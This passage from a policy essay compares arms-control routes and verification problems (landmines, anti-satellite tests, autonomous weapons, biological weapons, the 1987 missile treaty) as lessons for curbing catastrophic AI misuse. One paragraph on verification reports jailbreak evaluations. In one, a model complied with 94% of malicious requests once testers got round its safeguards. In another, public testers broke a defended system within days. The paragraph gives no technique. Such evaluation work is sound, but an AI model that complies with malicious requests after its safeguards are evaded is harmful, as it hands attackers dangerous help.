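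Axworthy's supporters let countries decide for themselves whether to join. To take full part in the final negotiations, in Oslo in September 1997, a government first had to declare its support for a ban, and the conference could adopt a text by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, another for the small mines that protect its anti-tank mines, a nine-year delay and a right to withdraw in wartime. In a consensus forum, it could have held up the treaty until it got these changes. Instead, the other delegations refused, the Americans withdrew their proposals, and the conference adopted the treaty the next day, less than a year after Axworthy had issued his invitation.

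The United States, Russia and China stayed out of the treaty, so it is a good test of how a rule affects states that reject it. More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines, and about a dozen still do or reserve the right to. Legal trade in them has nearly stopped. The United States has produced none since 1997 and has hardly used any since the Gulf War of 1991. China says its stockpile has fallen below five million, from an estimated 110 million. The political scientist Adam Bower argues in *Norms Without the Great Powers* that the treaty changed what even non-members consider acceptable.

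It is hard to know how much of this the treaty caused. The US Congress suspended exports in 1992, five years before the treaty, and an army with American air power needs mines less than most armies do. The campaign against mines may have influenced both the treaty and the non-members. The norm also proved weak where a non-member badly wanted the weapon. Russia has laid mines on a vast scale in Ukraine since 2022, and in November 2024 the Biden administration agreed to supply anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, which is a party to the treaty.

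Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia and cited the threat from it. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the text does not allow a country at war to withdraw before the war ends. More than 160 states remain, but most of them don't border a hostile country whose army has mines.

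These departures fit the assurance game, in which a country stops cooperating once it expects its rival to breach. The ban had lasted about 14 years in Finland and about 20 in the Baltic states, and for most of that time a large war seemed unlikely. If a group of middle powers renounced AI-assisted attacks on power grids, the members most exposed to Russian hackers would face the same pressure to leave.

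### One power's pledge, then a vote

A great power can also start by binding only itself. In November 2021, Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a ground-launched missile. The strike left more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris, and the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, had to shelter in their spacecraft. China had created an even larger debris cloud in 2007. The United States destroyed a satellite in 2008 and India did so in 2019, but both struck at lower altitudes, where debris falls out of orbit sooner.

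In April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris unilaterally committed the United States to stop conducting destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles fired from the ground, sea or air. Canada made the same commitment the next month, and New Zealand, Japan, Germany, Britain, South Korea, Australia and France were among those that followed before the end of the year. In December, less than eight months after Harris's announcement, the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, for a US-proposed resolution calling on all states to make the commitment.

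Russia and China voted against, along with Belarus, Bolivia, the Central African Republic, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua and Syria. India abstained. The two sides backed proposals that left their own preferred weapons largely unrestricted. Russian and Chinese diplomats objected that the pledge covered only tests, so the United States could still develop, keep and fire anti-satellite missiles. They said it gave up little, since it had already shown that it could hit a satellite. Russia and China preferred their own draft treaty, first presented in 2008, which would ban weapons in orbit and the use of force against satellites. American officials complained that this treaty would not restrict ground-based missiles and had no means of verification.

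No country is known to have carried out such a test between the pledge and the end of 2025. That is encouraging, but such tests were already rare. Only four countries have ever carried one out, and 11 years passed between the American test and the Indian one. The vote also did not settle the wider dispute. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to put in orbit, which the pledge would not cover. That year the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament, approved a broader resolution on responsible behaviour in space by 166 votes to 8 (United Nations, *In Nearly 50 Separate Recorded Votes, First Committee Approves 15 Drafts*). But in December 2025 the United States and Israel opposed an Assembly text on preventing an arms race in space, which 177 states supported (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions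 of Its First Committee*).

More than 50 countries have endorsed the declaration on responsible military use of AI that the United States launched in 2023, but Russia and China have not. The United States could easily announce a pledge against catastrophic misuse, such as a promise never to use AI to design a biological weapon. Rivals would have grounds for saying that it gave up nothing, since it already has a legal duty not to make such weapons. A pledge not to send AI-assisted hackers into foreign water systems would be more impressive because the United States would be giving up something it values, which is also why no president has made one.

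### The autonomous weapons talks

A group of governmental experts has led the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons since 2017. Bruun and colleagues describe how the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, introduced a "rolling text" in 2024 that he updated as the talks went on. Delegates increasingly favoured a two-tier structure, in which governments would ban autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully and restrict all the others.

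Much of the work in 2025 was arguing over single words in the description of the weapons, because the wording would determine which countries' weapons escaped the rules. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping "lethal". Most other countries wanted to delete it, since a rule on lethal weapons might not cover a drone that maims people or wrecks property. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the description to apply only to weapons that identify, select and engage a target. Others wanted to drop "identify", which would have widened the description.

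The talks also made progress. Most states accepted that weapons should be under "context-appropriate human control and judgment", though Austria and Pakistan thought the law already required this and the United States thought it was only good practice. In September 2025, 42 countries said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. A year later the group agreed on a definition, and the Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 countries had accepted it (AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026)). Campaigners thought the final report understated how far the talks had come but was good enough to start from (Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026)).

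That consensus required a major concession. American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending a draft and removed a requirement that a person check targets chosen by AI before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* (2026), which draws largely on The Guardian. Countries that wanted the requirement could have blocked the weaker text, but that would have left them with no text.

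The convention's parties met in November 2026 to decide what to do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations, and Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reported that around 100 countries supported binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russia also objected to the rules of procedure, which forced the conference to cancel some of its formal meetings. Diplomats told The Guardian that the Russian delegation was deliberately stalling, while the Americans were looking for a statement everyone could accept, though the Americans had suggested taking five years to agree on a mandate.

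Delegates argued over a few words until after four in the morning. The result gives the expert group two years to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus and to recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the way to a binding treaty was "still open", but the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one.

Both the great powers and the other countries were divided over a new protocol. According to The Guardian, China and Iran supported one or said they were open to it, while Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred something non-binding. China's position may commit it to less than it seems to, because since 2018 its diplomats have defined the weapons they would ban so narrowly that few real ones would qualify. Even so, Russia and the United States can no longer count on China to share the blame for opposing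 a protocol.

The convention's members have not agreed to limit another type of weapon since they banned blinding lasers in 1995. Armies already depend on autonomy in a way they never depended on those lasers. *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine use AI to steer themselves over the last 500 metres to a target. Governments have more of these weapons to protect from limits with each year of talks.

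### Votes on military AI at the United Nations

Since 2023 the opponents of autonomous weapons have also gone to the General Assembly, where Russia can't block them. Its First Committee votes on disarmament resolutions in the autumn, and the full Assembly votes on them again, usually in December. In the 2023 committee vote on the first autonomous weapons resolution, 164 states voted in favour, five voted against, including Russia and India, and China abstained, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. Support fell to 161 in 2024 and 156 in 2025. In October 2026 it rose to 163, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The Red Cross described the 2026 text as a call to negotiate an instrument.

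Four votes with around 160 states in favour suggest that the campaign has already persuaded nearly everyone it can. But the United States, a critical state, voted for the resolution in the full Assembly in 2024 and against it in 2025. Bruun and colleagues think the change of administration probably helps to explain the reversal, along with wider tensions. Poland, which was by then leaving the landmine treaty, abstained in 2025.

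The Assembly voted on three resolutions about military AI in December 2025:

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstained | Nuclear powers against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Autonomous weapons** | 164 | 6 | 7 | Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| **Military AI in general** | 167 | 5 | 5 | Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| **AI in nuclear command** | 118 | 9 | 44 | Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

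Mexico and other countries proposed the resolution on nuclear command because they feared that a technical fault in an AI system could set off a nuclear weapon, according to NHK's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025). The resolution demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems until states eliminate the weapons. Six nuclear powers voted against it, although the United States, Britain and France had jointly promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions about using nuclear weapons, and the United States had affirmed something similar with China in 2024.

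The nuclear-armed governments that voted against the resolution were probably objecting to the text and the states that proposed it more than to the principle of human control. Their own promises concern decisions to use nuclear weapons, while the resolution covered whole command and communication systems, where armed forces may want AI to sort radar and satellite data. The clause about eliminating nuclear weapons also made the resolution harder for them to support. Reading their votes as a rejection of human control would be misleading, but the vote does show that a rule they might accept from one another, or write for themselves, became unacceptable when states without nuclear weapons demanded it.

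The resolution on military AI in general had wide support, partly because it required so little. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored it with 66 other countries. It arranged three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, but Russia and the United States would not support even that.

### The military AI summits

The Netherlands and South Korea had already started a series of meetings outside the UN, the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action at the first, in The Hague in February 2023. The hosts did not invite Russia. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, a similar number endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action", but China did not. The third took place in Spain in February 2026, five months late. Only 35 countries signed, and neither the United States nor China was among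 them.

The summits did not require consensus, so a country that disliked a text could decline to sign it. This made declarations easy to produce and easy to ignore. The hosts intended the texts to become more specific as the series went on, and they did, but the great powers dropped out one after the other. Many of the countries that declined to sign in Spain must also have been among the 167 that had voted for the Dutch and South Korean resolution only two months earlier. Signing a statement about what their own armies should do was a bigger commitment than voting for three days of discussion.

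The number of initiatives on military AI adds to the difficulty. Sweijs and Romansky counted at least seven in 2024. Governments told the UN secretary-general in 2025 that efforts outside the UN, though useful, could fragment the subject and weaken more inclusive talks. A government under pressure can always say that the question belongs in another forum. The United States did this with landmines when it preferred the Conference on Disarmament, although it had a good reason, since Russia and China would be there.

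### What middle powers can do without the great powers

Canada, Austria and Norway gave up little of military value when they banned mines, and nobody could punish them for it. Middle powers are in a weaker position on AI. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, argues that fear of losing access to the best models has made these countries less willing to adopt strict rules. Britain has put investment ahead of regulation. The European Union has shifted from safety towards "competitiveness", partly because it fears an American backlash. Many developing countries depend on technology from the United States or China and would rather secure a supply than set conditions on it.

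That diagnosis is persuasive about rules that would slow AI down, but middle powers can do several things that don't require them to confront their suppliers, such as policing their own territory. A terrorist who uses an American model to design a pathogen still needs a laboratory and may order genetic material from a company in Europe or Asia. If many countries required such companies to screen their orders, attackers would have fewer places to buy that material, whatever the United States and China did about the models.

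Middle powers can also prepare a text. Austria had a draft ready when Axworthy made his announcement, and Mexico had wording ready when the superpowers needed support for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Mexico's is the more useful example for AI because it didn't depend on excluding anyone. The superpowers wrote the central prohibition, and other countries secured changes that made the treaty fairer in exchange for joining. Middle powers could work out now what they would want in return for supporting a Chinese-American rule on AI misuse, rather than waiting to see the finished text.

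Some countries have more direct power. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips use. In theory, the Dutch and South Korean governments could allow sales only to countries that accept safeguards. But the United States treats this supply chain as an instrument of its own policy, as its export controls show, and both countries rely on the United States for their defence. They are unlikely to threaten to cut off its supplies over a rule that it opposes.

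Middle powers can't stand in for the states that build frontier models. Sweijs and Romansky say that to affect behaviour, a norm must be adoptable by key actors, as well as verifiable and enforceable. They quote the observation that powerful states have "many more opportunities" to persuade others of their views. Middle powers lack that advantage, and they also don't control the technology that an AI norm would regulate.

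### When to go ahead without critical states

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons are now considering whether to leave the consensus forum. Bruun and colleagues mention as alternatives the General Assembly and a separate process outside the UN, modelled on the bans on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch told the November conference that states can agree a treaty in 15 months. She is right about the speed, but the value of such a treaty would depend on how the danger works.

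Each country's landmines are a separate source of danger, so clearing them makes people there safer whatever other countries do. Mozambique became safer when it cleared its mines, even though the United States had not signed the treaty banning them. Safeguards on frontier models are different because attackers can use whichever model is least protected. If 150 countries without frontier developers adopted strict safeguards, a terrorist would still use a model from one of the two countries with such developers, and the treaty might have no effect on the chance of an attack.

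A treaty made without the great powers can also hinder a later agreement with them, as happened with cluster munitions. More than 100 countries adopted a ban in Dublin in 2008, without the United States, Russia or China. Those three held most of the world's stocks, and they went on negotiating weaker limits under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2011 the United States backed a draft that would have prohibited cluster munitions made before 1980. About 50 governments, most of them supporters of the ban, refused because they did not want international law to approve the newer ones. The convention's consensus rule, which had earlier frustrated them, allowed them to block the draft. They preserved the ban's standard, but the largest holders accepted no limits. Someone who cared only about reducing stocks might have taken the deal, though campaigners still defend the refusal,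 and little was lost if the old weapons were due for retirement anyway.

The treaty banning nuclear weapons is a harsher example. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt it after negotiations that every nuclear power boycotted. On the same day, the United States, Britain and France said they did not intend ever to join. The treaty's supporters hoped to stigmatise the weapons in the long run, and a decade may be too short to judge whether that will work. So far, however, the nuclear powers, which now agree on little else, have been united in opposing it.

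A text without critical states is therefore most useful when its members' own restraint protects people and the absent governments can join later without admitting guilt. Those governments are easier to bring closer if they help draft the text and some of their allies sign it. The United States took part in the 1997 Oslo talks on banning landmines, and American officials spent years afterwards explaining how close their policy was to the treaty's. A text is more likely to harden the divide if its main purpose is to condemn weapons that the absent states consider vital. By these criteria, a treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia and the United States could still do some good if China joined. It would put pressure on Washington that a treaty signed only by middle powers would not.

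For catastrophic misuse, the choice of coalition and forum should depend on the rule. Willing states can begin work at once on rules for laboratories and gene suppliers, and on domestic criminal law. Little will happen on safeguards for frontier models until the United States and China agree, so talks should start with those two and bring in other countries before the wording is fixed. A ban on state attacks would need Russia as well. A consensus forum could include all three, but given what happened in Geneva, any rule it produced would probably be weak or late. A public pledge could at least begin that process, provided rivals could see that the state making it had given something up.

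| Route | Speed | Membership | Strength | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Great powers first** (Non-Proliferation Treaty) | 31 months from the first draft to a joint text, once both sides wanted one | Critical states at the start, then nearly everyone | Binding, with inspections for states without nuclear weapons | Other countries resent the privileges, or the leaders never agree |
| **Willing states first** (landmine ban) | 14 months from invitation to signature | Broad, but without the largest military powers | Binding and strict for members, with uneven influence on others | Members that face an armed non-member leave |
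| **Pledge, then a vote** (anti-satellite tests) | Under eight months from pledge to UN vote | The pledger and its friends, then a large majority of voters | Political only, and narrow | Rivals call the pledge self-serving and vote against it |
| **Consensus talks** (autonomous weapons) | More than ten years so far, with two more agreed | Everyone, including the states that object | Undecided: the text may or may not be binding | One state delays or weakens the text |
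| **Voluntary summit** (military AI) | One declaration per meeting | Whoever chooses to sign | Political only | The great powers stop signing as the text becomes specific |

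## Securing agreement when breaches are hard to see

A government that promised not to use AI against another country's power grid might keep its word for years and still be unable to prove it. Its rival would want to inspect the military networks where officers would prepare such an attack, and no government would allow that. Verification means gathering evidence that another party is keeping a commitment. The bigger difficulty is often that inspectors would learn more than whether the commitment was kept, though much writing on AI agreements treats verification as an engineering problem.

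### The trade-off between transparency and security

Arms races are expensive, so states ought to agree limits more often than they do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) finds that the usual explanation, each side's fear that the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete, because a state that wanted to prove its compliance could let in as many inspectors as its rival asked for. The paper models why states seldom offer such access.

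In the model, one state could arm in secret and the other tries to monitor it. The monitoring state needs a high enough chance of detecting cheating to deter it, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. The monitored state needs to know that inspections won't reveal so much that its rival might prefer to abandon the deal and use the information to attack or to arm itself. This is the security requirement.

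Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, the transparency requirement is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects a programme that hasn't yet succeeded. *S* is the most the deal could be worth to the state, compared with having no deal. *G* is what the state would gain from the new weapon, and *k* is the cost of the programme. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, because the state forfeits the deal if its rival catches it or once the finished weapon becomes known. The right side is the expected gain.

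Suppose λ is 10%, *S* is 20, *k* is 1 and *G* is 60. The state will comply if 2 + 18τ is at least 5, so a one-in-six chance of detection is enough. If the weapon were worth 120, the chance would have to be one in two. Suppose also that any inspections able to catch a cheat more than 40% of the time would show the rival where to strike. The two states could then make a deal on the first weapon but not on the second, because inspections thorough enough to deter cheating on the second would be too dangerous to accept.

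Coe and Vaynman argue that distrust alone doesn't prevent agreement. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, inspectors could watch everything, and states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. In their account, the obstacle is that inspections can also expose other secrets kept near the weapon.

The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleships without inspectors. Spies and newspapers could count the ships, which took years to build in the open. Talks on aircraft failed because a factory could switch from airliners to bombers, and Britain refused the inspections that might have resolved this problem. Its officials feared that inspectors would discover how small its stocks of war material were.

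Coe and Vaynman's most painful case is Iraq in the 1990s. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors, above all at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that both hid the programmes and protected him. He had reason to fear inspections, because the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman think that without this trade-off between openness and security, Iraq would have opened up to inspectors and avoided the 2003 war. That is doubtful if the US government wanted Saddam gone whatever the inspectors found.

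### Why AI makes the trade-off severe

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses and how widely armed forces and the economy depend on them. Inspectors have to go inside a nuclear plant to check what it is making, but they learn little there about a country's tanks or aircraft, because such plants stand apart from most other military and industrial activity. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets, but they raised no wider security concern and saw that inspections could reassure Moscow.

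Arms control agreements have almost never covered technologies that are widely used and whose military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart, such as drones and cyber weapons. Vaynman and Volpe expect the same of AI. An inspector would need to see a military model's inner workings to find out what it was for, and the same model might also sort satellite images and plan supply routes. The inspector might not understand what he saw, either. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can check, while methods for interpreting neural networks don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

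This forecast is based on older technologies and concerns limits on military capability. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments regulate behaviour instead, and accept that nobody can respond until the damage is done. That delay may be tolerable when a ministry is hacked, but hardly when the damage is an epidemic. Katzke and Futerman think weak verification might be enough for an agreement on superintelligence, but they consider arms control for AI in general unlikely to succeed.

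### The Biological Weapons Convention: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and banned a whole class of weapons without providing for routine inspections. The American government accepted this partly because Richard Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969. A member that suspected another of a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

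In 1973 the Soviet Union began a secret weapons programme under an organisation called Biopreparat. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) reports that it employed more than 50,000 people, stockpiled anthrax and smallpox, and prepared some agents for delivery by intercontinental missile. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and nobody could make them open the laboratory. Western governments learned how large the programme was only when two of its scientists defected, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the country had breached the Biological Weapons Convention.

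The lack of inspectors also hurt the side that complied. The United States had destroyed its stockpile, but Alibek later wrote that he and his colleagues hadn't believed Nixon and assumed that the Americans were hiding their work better. Even if the two countries were in an assurance game, American restraint couldn't reassure the Soviets, because they had no way to verify it.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent the second half of the 1990s negotiating a verification protocol, which the United States rejected in 2001. Wasil and colleagues give two reasons for the refusal. An American ambassador said that a cheat could still hide "significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities", and there was concern about companies' proprietary information. More thorough inspections would have answered the ambassador's objection but increased the concern about proprietary information.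 Prior (2026) reported in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* that the convention still had no inspection body in November 2026.

### The 1987 missile treaty: a ban with inspectors

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Many of these missiles were on launchers that could move at night, so satellites could not count them reliably. According to Coe and Vaynman, American negotiators first proposed inspections of any missile site at any time. The Soviet Union refused. American officials then realised that they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors could have studied American radar and stealth technology.

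The negotiators made progress by agreeing to more limited inspections. Each side would station inspectors permanently at only one of the other's missile factories. At the Soviet factory, in Votkinsk, the Americans used a sensor that could show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Everyone understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals' objections protected bureaucratic incompetence more than military strength.

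Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, between the failed talks and the successful ones. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty about a rival's politics, such as after a change of leader, can make arms control possible. States that had relied on informal understandings hedge with lightly monitored agreements, while those that had expected deception take a calculated risk on agreements with intensive verification. The missile treaty fits the second pattern. If she is right, a new leader in Washington or Beijing might be an opportunity as well as a danger.

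By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had provided, and each side then relied on its own intelligence. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. It said Russia had flown the missile a long distance from a fixed launcher and a short distance from a mobile one. Either test could be legal by itself, but together they showed that Russia had a mobile missile of forbidden range. Russia denied this and accused the United States of deploying launchers in Romania that could fire cruise missiles. The United States left the treaty in August 2019, also complaining that China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists the treaty among several abandoned ones that had made East-West relations more predictable.

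Even if inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty had continued, inspectors visiting the factories and bases of the old missiles might never have seen Russia's new one. American intelligence did find it, but for five years after the public accusation, the United States stayed in the treaty and couldn't persuade Russia to give the missile up. Detecting a breach therefore helps only if governments have decided how to respond.

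### What there is to check

An AI agreement might require a government to make its companies guard dangerous capabilities, to avoid using AI in certain ways, or to avoid building certain systems. Breaches of these commitments would leave very different evidence.

**Making companies guard their models.** A rival can read a country's laws and its developers' published safety reports, and can test released models without asking permission. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. An American agency has an interest in such a result, but DeepSeek had published the weights, so Chinese officials could repeat the test. They would find it harder to test the leading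 American models, because the companies that make them keep the weights secret and try to block users in China.

A failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes a system that withstood about 3,000 hours of attacks by paid testers, none of whom got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days. Tests on public models also provide no evidence about models that a company keeps for itself or its government, or about how well it protects the weights from theft. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, explicitly excludes how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

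A breach of a promise not to use AI in a forbidden way may be invisible before an attack. An officer can run an ordinary model on a classified network, where the same session could serve defence or attack, and satellites cannot reveal the intent. An informant might reveal a plan, or a defender might find hostile software in a water company's computers before it is used, but neither can be relied on. Work on a pathogen needs a laboratory as well as a model, which gives spies more to look for. But the Soviet bioweapons organisation Biopreparat had tens of thousands of staff and still hid its scale for well over a decade.

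**Not building a forbidden system.** Large data centres are easier to spot because they use a lot of electricity. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an analysis suggesting that outsiders could detect a secret site with the computing power of 10,000 H100 chips, though it warns that this figure comes from one study and that smaller sites might be detectable too. At the speed assumed earlier for these chips, a site of that size would need over nine months to perform 10²⁶ operations, but only about three days to perform 10²⁴, the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. So this method looks much more useful for enforcing a high limit than a low one.

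Research is harder to monitor than computing because a better algorithm may fit in a notebook. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible mechanisms for finding covert projects, monitoring declared laboratories, checking how declared chips are used and limiting proliferation more broadly. Several would intrude on privacy or require much more research, and governments may not accept such burdens. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) judged governments less willing to accept burdensome verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI was a low priority for security officials. It expected that to change if the risks became more pressing, and AI has since been on the agenda at presidential summits.

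### Rules whose breach the other side can see

American and Soviet warships regularly harassed each other in the 1960s. An American destroyer, the USS *Walker*, collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in 1967, and the following year a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. Neither government wanted such an incident to start a war, but neither would accept limits on its fleet.

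In May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement in Moscow on incidents at sea. It required captains to keep clear of each other's formations, to signal their intentions, and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. It did not limit the fleets themselves. The navies passed complaints through their attachés and met every year to review them, with officers doing most of the talking. They needed no inspectors because the captain on the receiving end could see a breach and photograph it.

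Serious incidents became less common, and the annual meetings continued through the worst years of the 1980s. But the agreement did not settle disputes about where ships could go. In 1988 Soviet vessels deliberately bumped two American warships sailing through Soviet-claimed waters in the Black Sea.

Rules of this kind suit AI when the victim can recognise a breach. For example, two governments might agree that their hackers will never leave self-spreading software in a hospital's network. Defenders who found such software could study it and raise the matter privately. They would often struggle to prove who put it there, a problem the captain of the *Walker* didn't have, so this rule would deter less than the naval one. But neither country would have to show the other a model or a data centre.

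### Confidence-building measures

The naval agreement is an early example of a confidence-building measure, a step that lowers the risk of misreading a rival without limiting its capabilities. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) list measures for AI, including crisis hotlines, incident sharing, published descriptions of models, labels that show where content came from, joint exercises, and shared data and evaluations. The list followed a workshop held by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley. They note that governments can start small, change such measures as the technology develops, and discard them more easily than a treaty.

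Notification is probably the simplest of these. Since 1988 an agreement has required the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, to announce launches of long-range ballistic missiles at least a day in advance, so that nobody mistakes a test for an attack. Governments could announce very large training runs in the same way, as the United States and China have agreed to do for some AI threats. A rival could then compare an announced run with the data centre's size and electricity supply. Silence is harder to interpret, because a government that announces nothing may have nothing to announce or may be hiding a run.

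Rival governments could also share testing methods. If Chinese and American institutes used the same test for whether a model helps with pathogens, each could run it on its own country's models and exchange the scores. Shoker and colleagues think governments can cooperate on safety without giving away advances in performance, because the two are separate areas of research. That is more plausible for a method of labelling images than for a test of weapons knowledge, because the test questions may themselves be dangerous and would show a rival what the testers know. Institutes could agree on the procedure and publish harmless sample questions while each kept its dangerous ones secret.

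Leaders can also make reciprocal statements. In September 1991 George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and from its ships. Gorbachev answered with similar steps eight days later. Without a treaty or inspectors, the two countries removed thousands of warheads from service far faster than negotiators could have arranged. American officials later doubted that Russia had done everything it promised, but they had no agreed way to check. The method worked as well as it did because both leaders already wanted to get rid of the weapons, which were a liability as the Soviet Union fell apart.

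These measures can't be relied on much by themselves. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention introduced annual reports on their laboratories and disease outbreaks in 1987, while Biopreparat was still operating, but the reports did not expose it. Governments also tend to suspend talks when relations are at their worst. China suspended its maritime safety talks with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan.

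### Review dates and exit clauses

A government that can't see whether its rival is complying will be more willing to sign an agreement if it can leave it. Finke's paper examines how an agreement to cap the computing power used in AI training might end. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed, that some other country could still catch up, and that nobody can switch off anyone else's data centres. He argues that the main reason to comply would then be the damage a breach would do to a country's reputation.

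None of the earlier treaties Finke surveyed specifies the conditions under which it would no longer be needed. They mostly deal with members that want to leave early. Finke considers several tests for when to relax the cap and finds a weakness in each. A fixed date is easy to verify but doesn't show whether AI has become safer. Experts might judge safety better, but governments would dislike handing them the decision. A long period without AI incidents might seem reassuring, but somebody who wanted to keep the cap could stage an incident.

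Finke therefore recommends a cap that lasts five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If governments couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end. A member could withdraw earlier, after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. He chose that period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a signatory that saw an outsider catching up could build in time to stay ahead. In a study of 86 international agreements, 28% had notice periods this short or shorter. If no outsider could catch up, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

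The withdrawal clause that reassures nervous governments also lets a country get a head start by preparing quietly before it gives notice. That country could be ready to train a larger model four months after giving notice. A longer notice period gives the remaining members more time to respond. The Washington Naval Treaty required two years' notice, so when Japan announced its departure in December 1934, the other navies had until the end of 1936 to adjust.

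Countries have less use for exit clauses when they can cheat undetected. The Biological Weapons Convention lets a member leave on three months' notice if it explains its reasons to the Security Council, and Finke reports that no country has ever done so. The Soviet Union had no need to withdraw, because it could secretly build the weapons while remaining a member. An exit clause would be of similarly little use in a norm against catastrophic AI misuse, since no government would give notice that it will soon consider itself free to start an epidemic. The prohibition might as well be permanent. Review dates make more sense for the parts that will become outdated, such as the list of tests or the models they cover. A government could then reject a new test without renouncing the whole agreement.

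### Does an unverifiable norm bind only the honest?

Many sceptics think a rule without verification is worse than no rule, because democracies would comply while closed states signed and did as they liked. Journalists, legislators and disgruntled officials make secret violations risky in a democracy. NIPP (2026), an American think tank critical of arms control, adds that Washington is so anxious to protect negotiations that it avoids confronting violations and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The biological weapons ban and the last years of the missile treaty both support this view. If the United States gave up AI-assisted attacks on power grids and China or Russia only pretended to, the United States would have lost a weapon and got nothing in return.

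A state loses little by keeping some rules, even if the other side cheats. The United States gave up biological weapons before any treaty required it to, while it still had a nuclear deterrent, and saw no reason to rebuild them when it learned about the Soviet Union's secret programme. Moscow got little use from that programme. It couldn't threaten anyone with weapons it denied having, and the Sverdlovsk leak killed its own citizens. The breach was still dangerous, since a war or a worse accident could have spread smallpox around the world.

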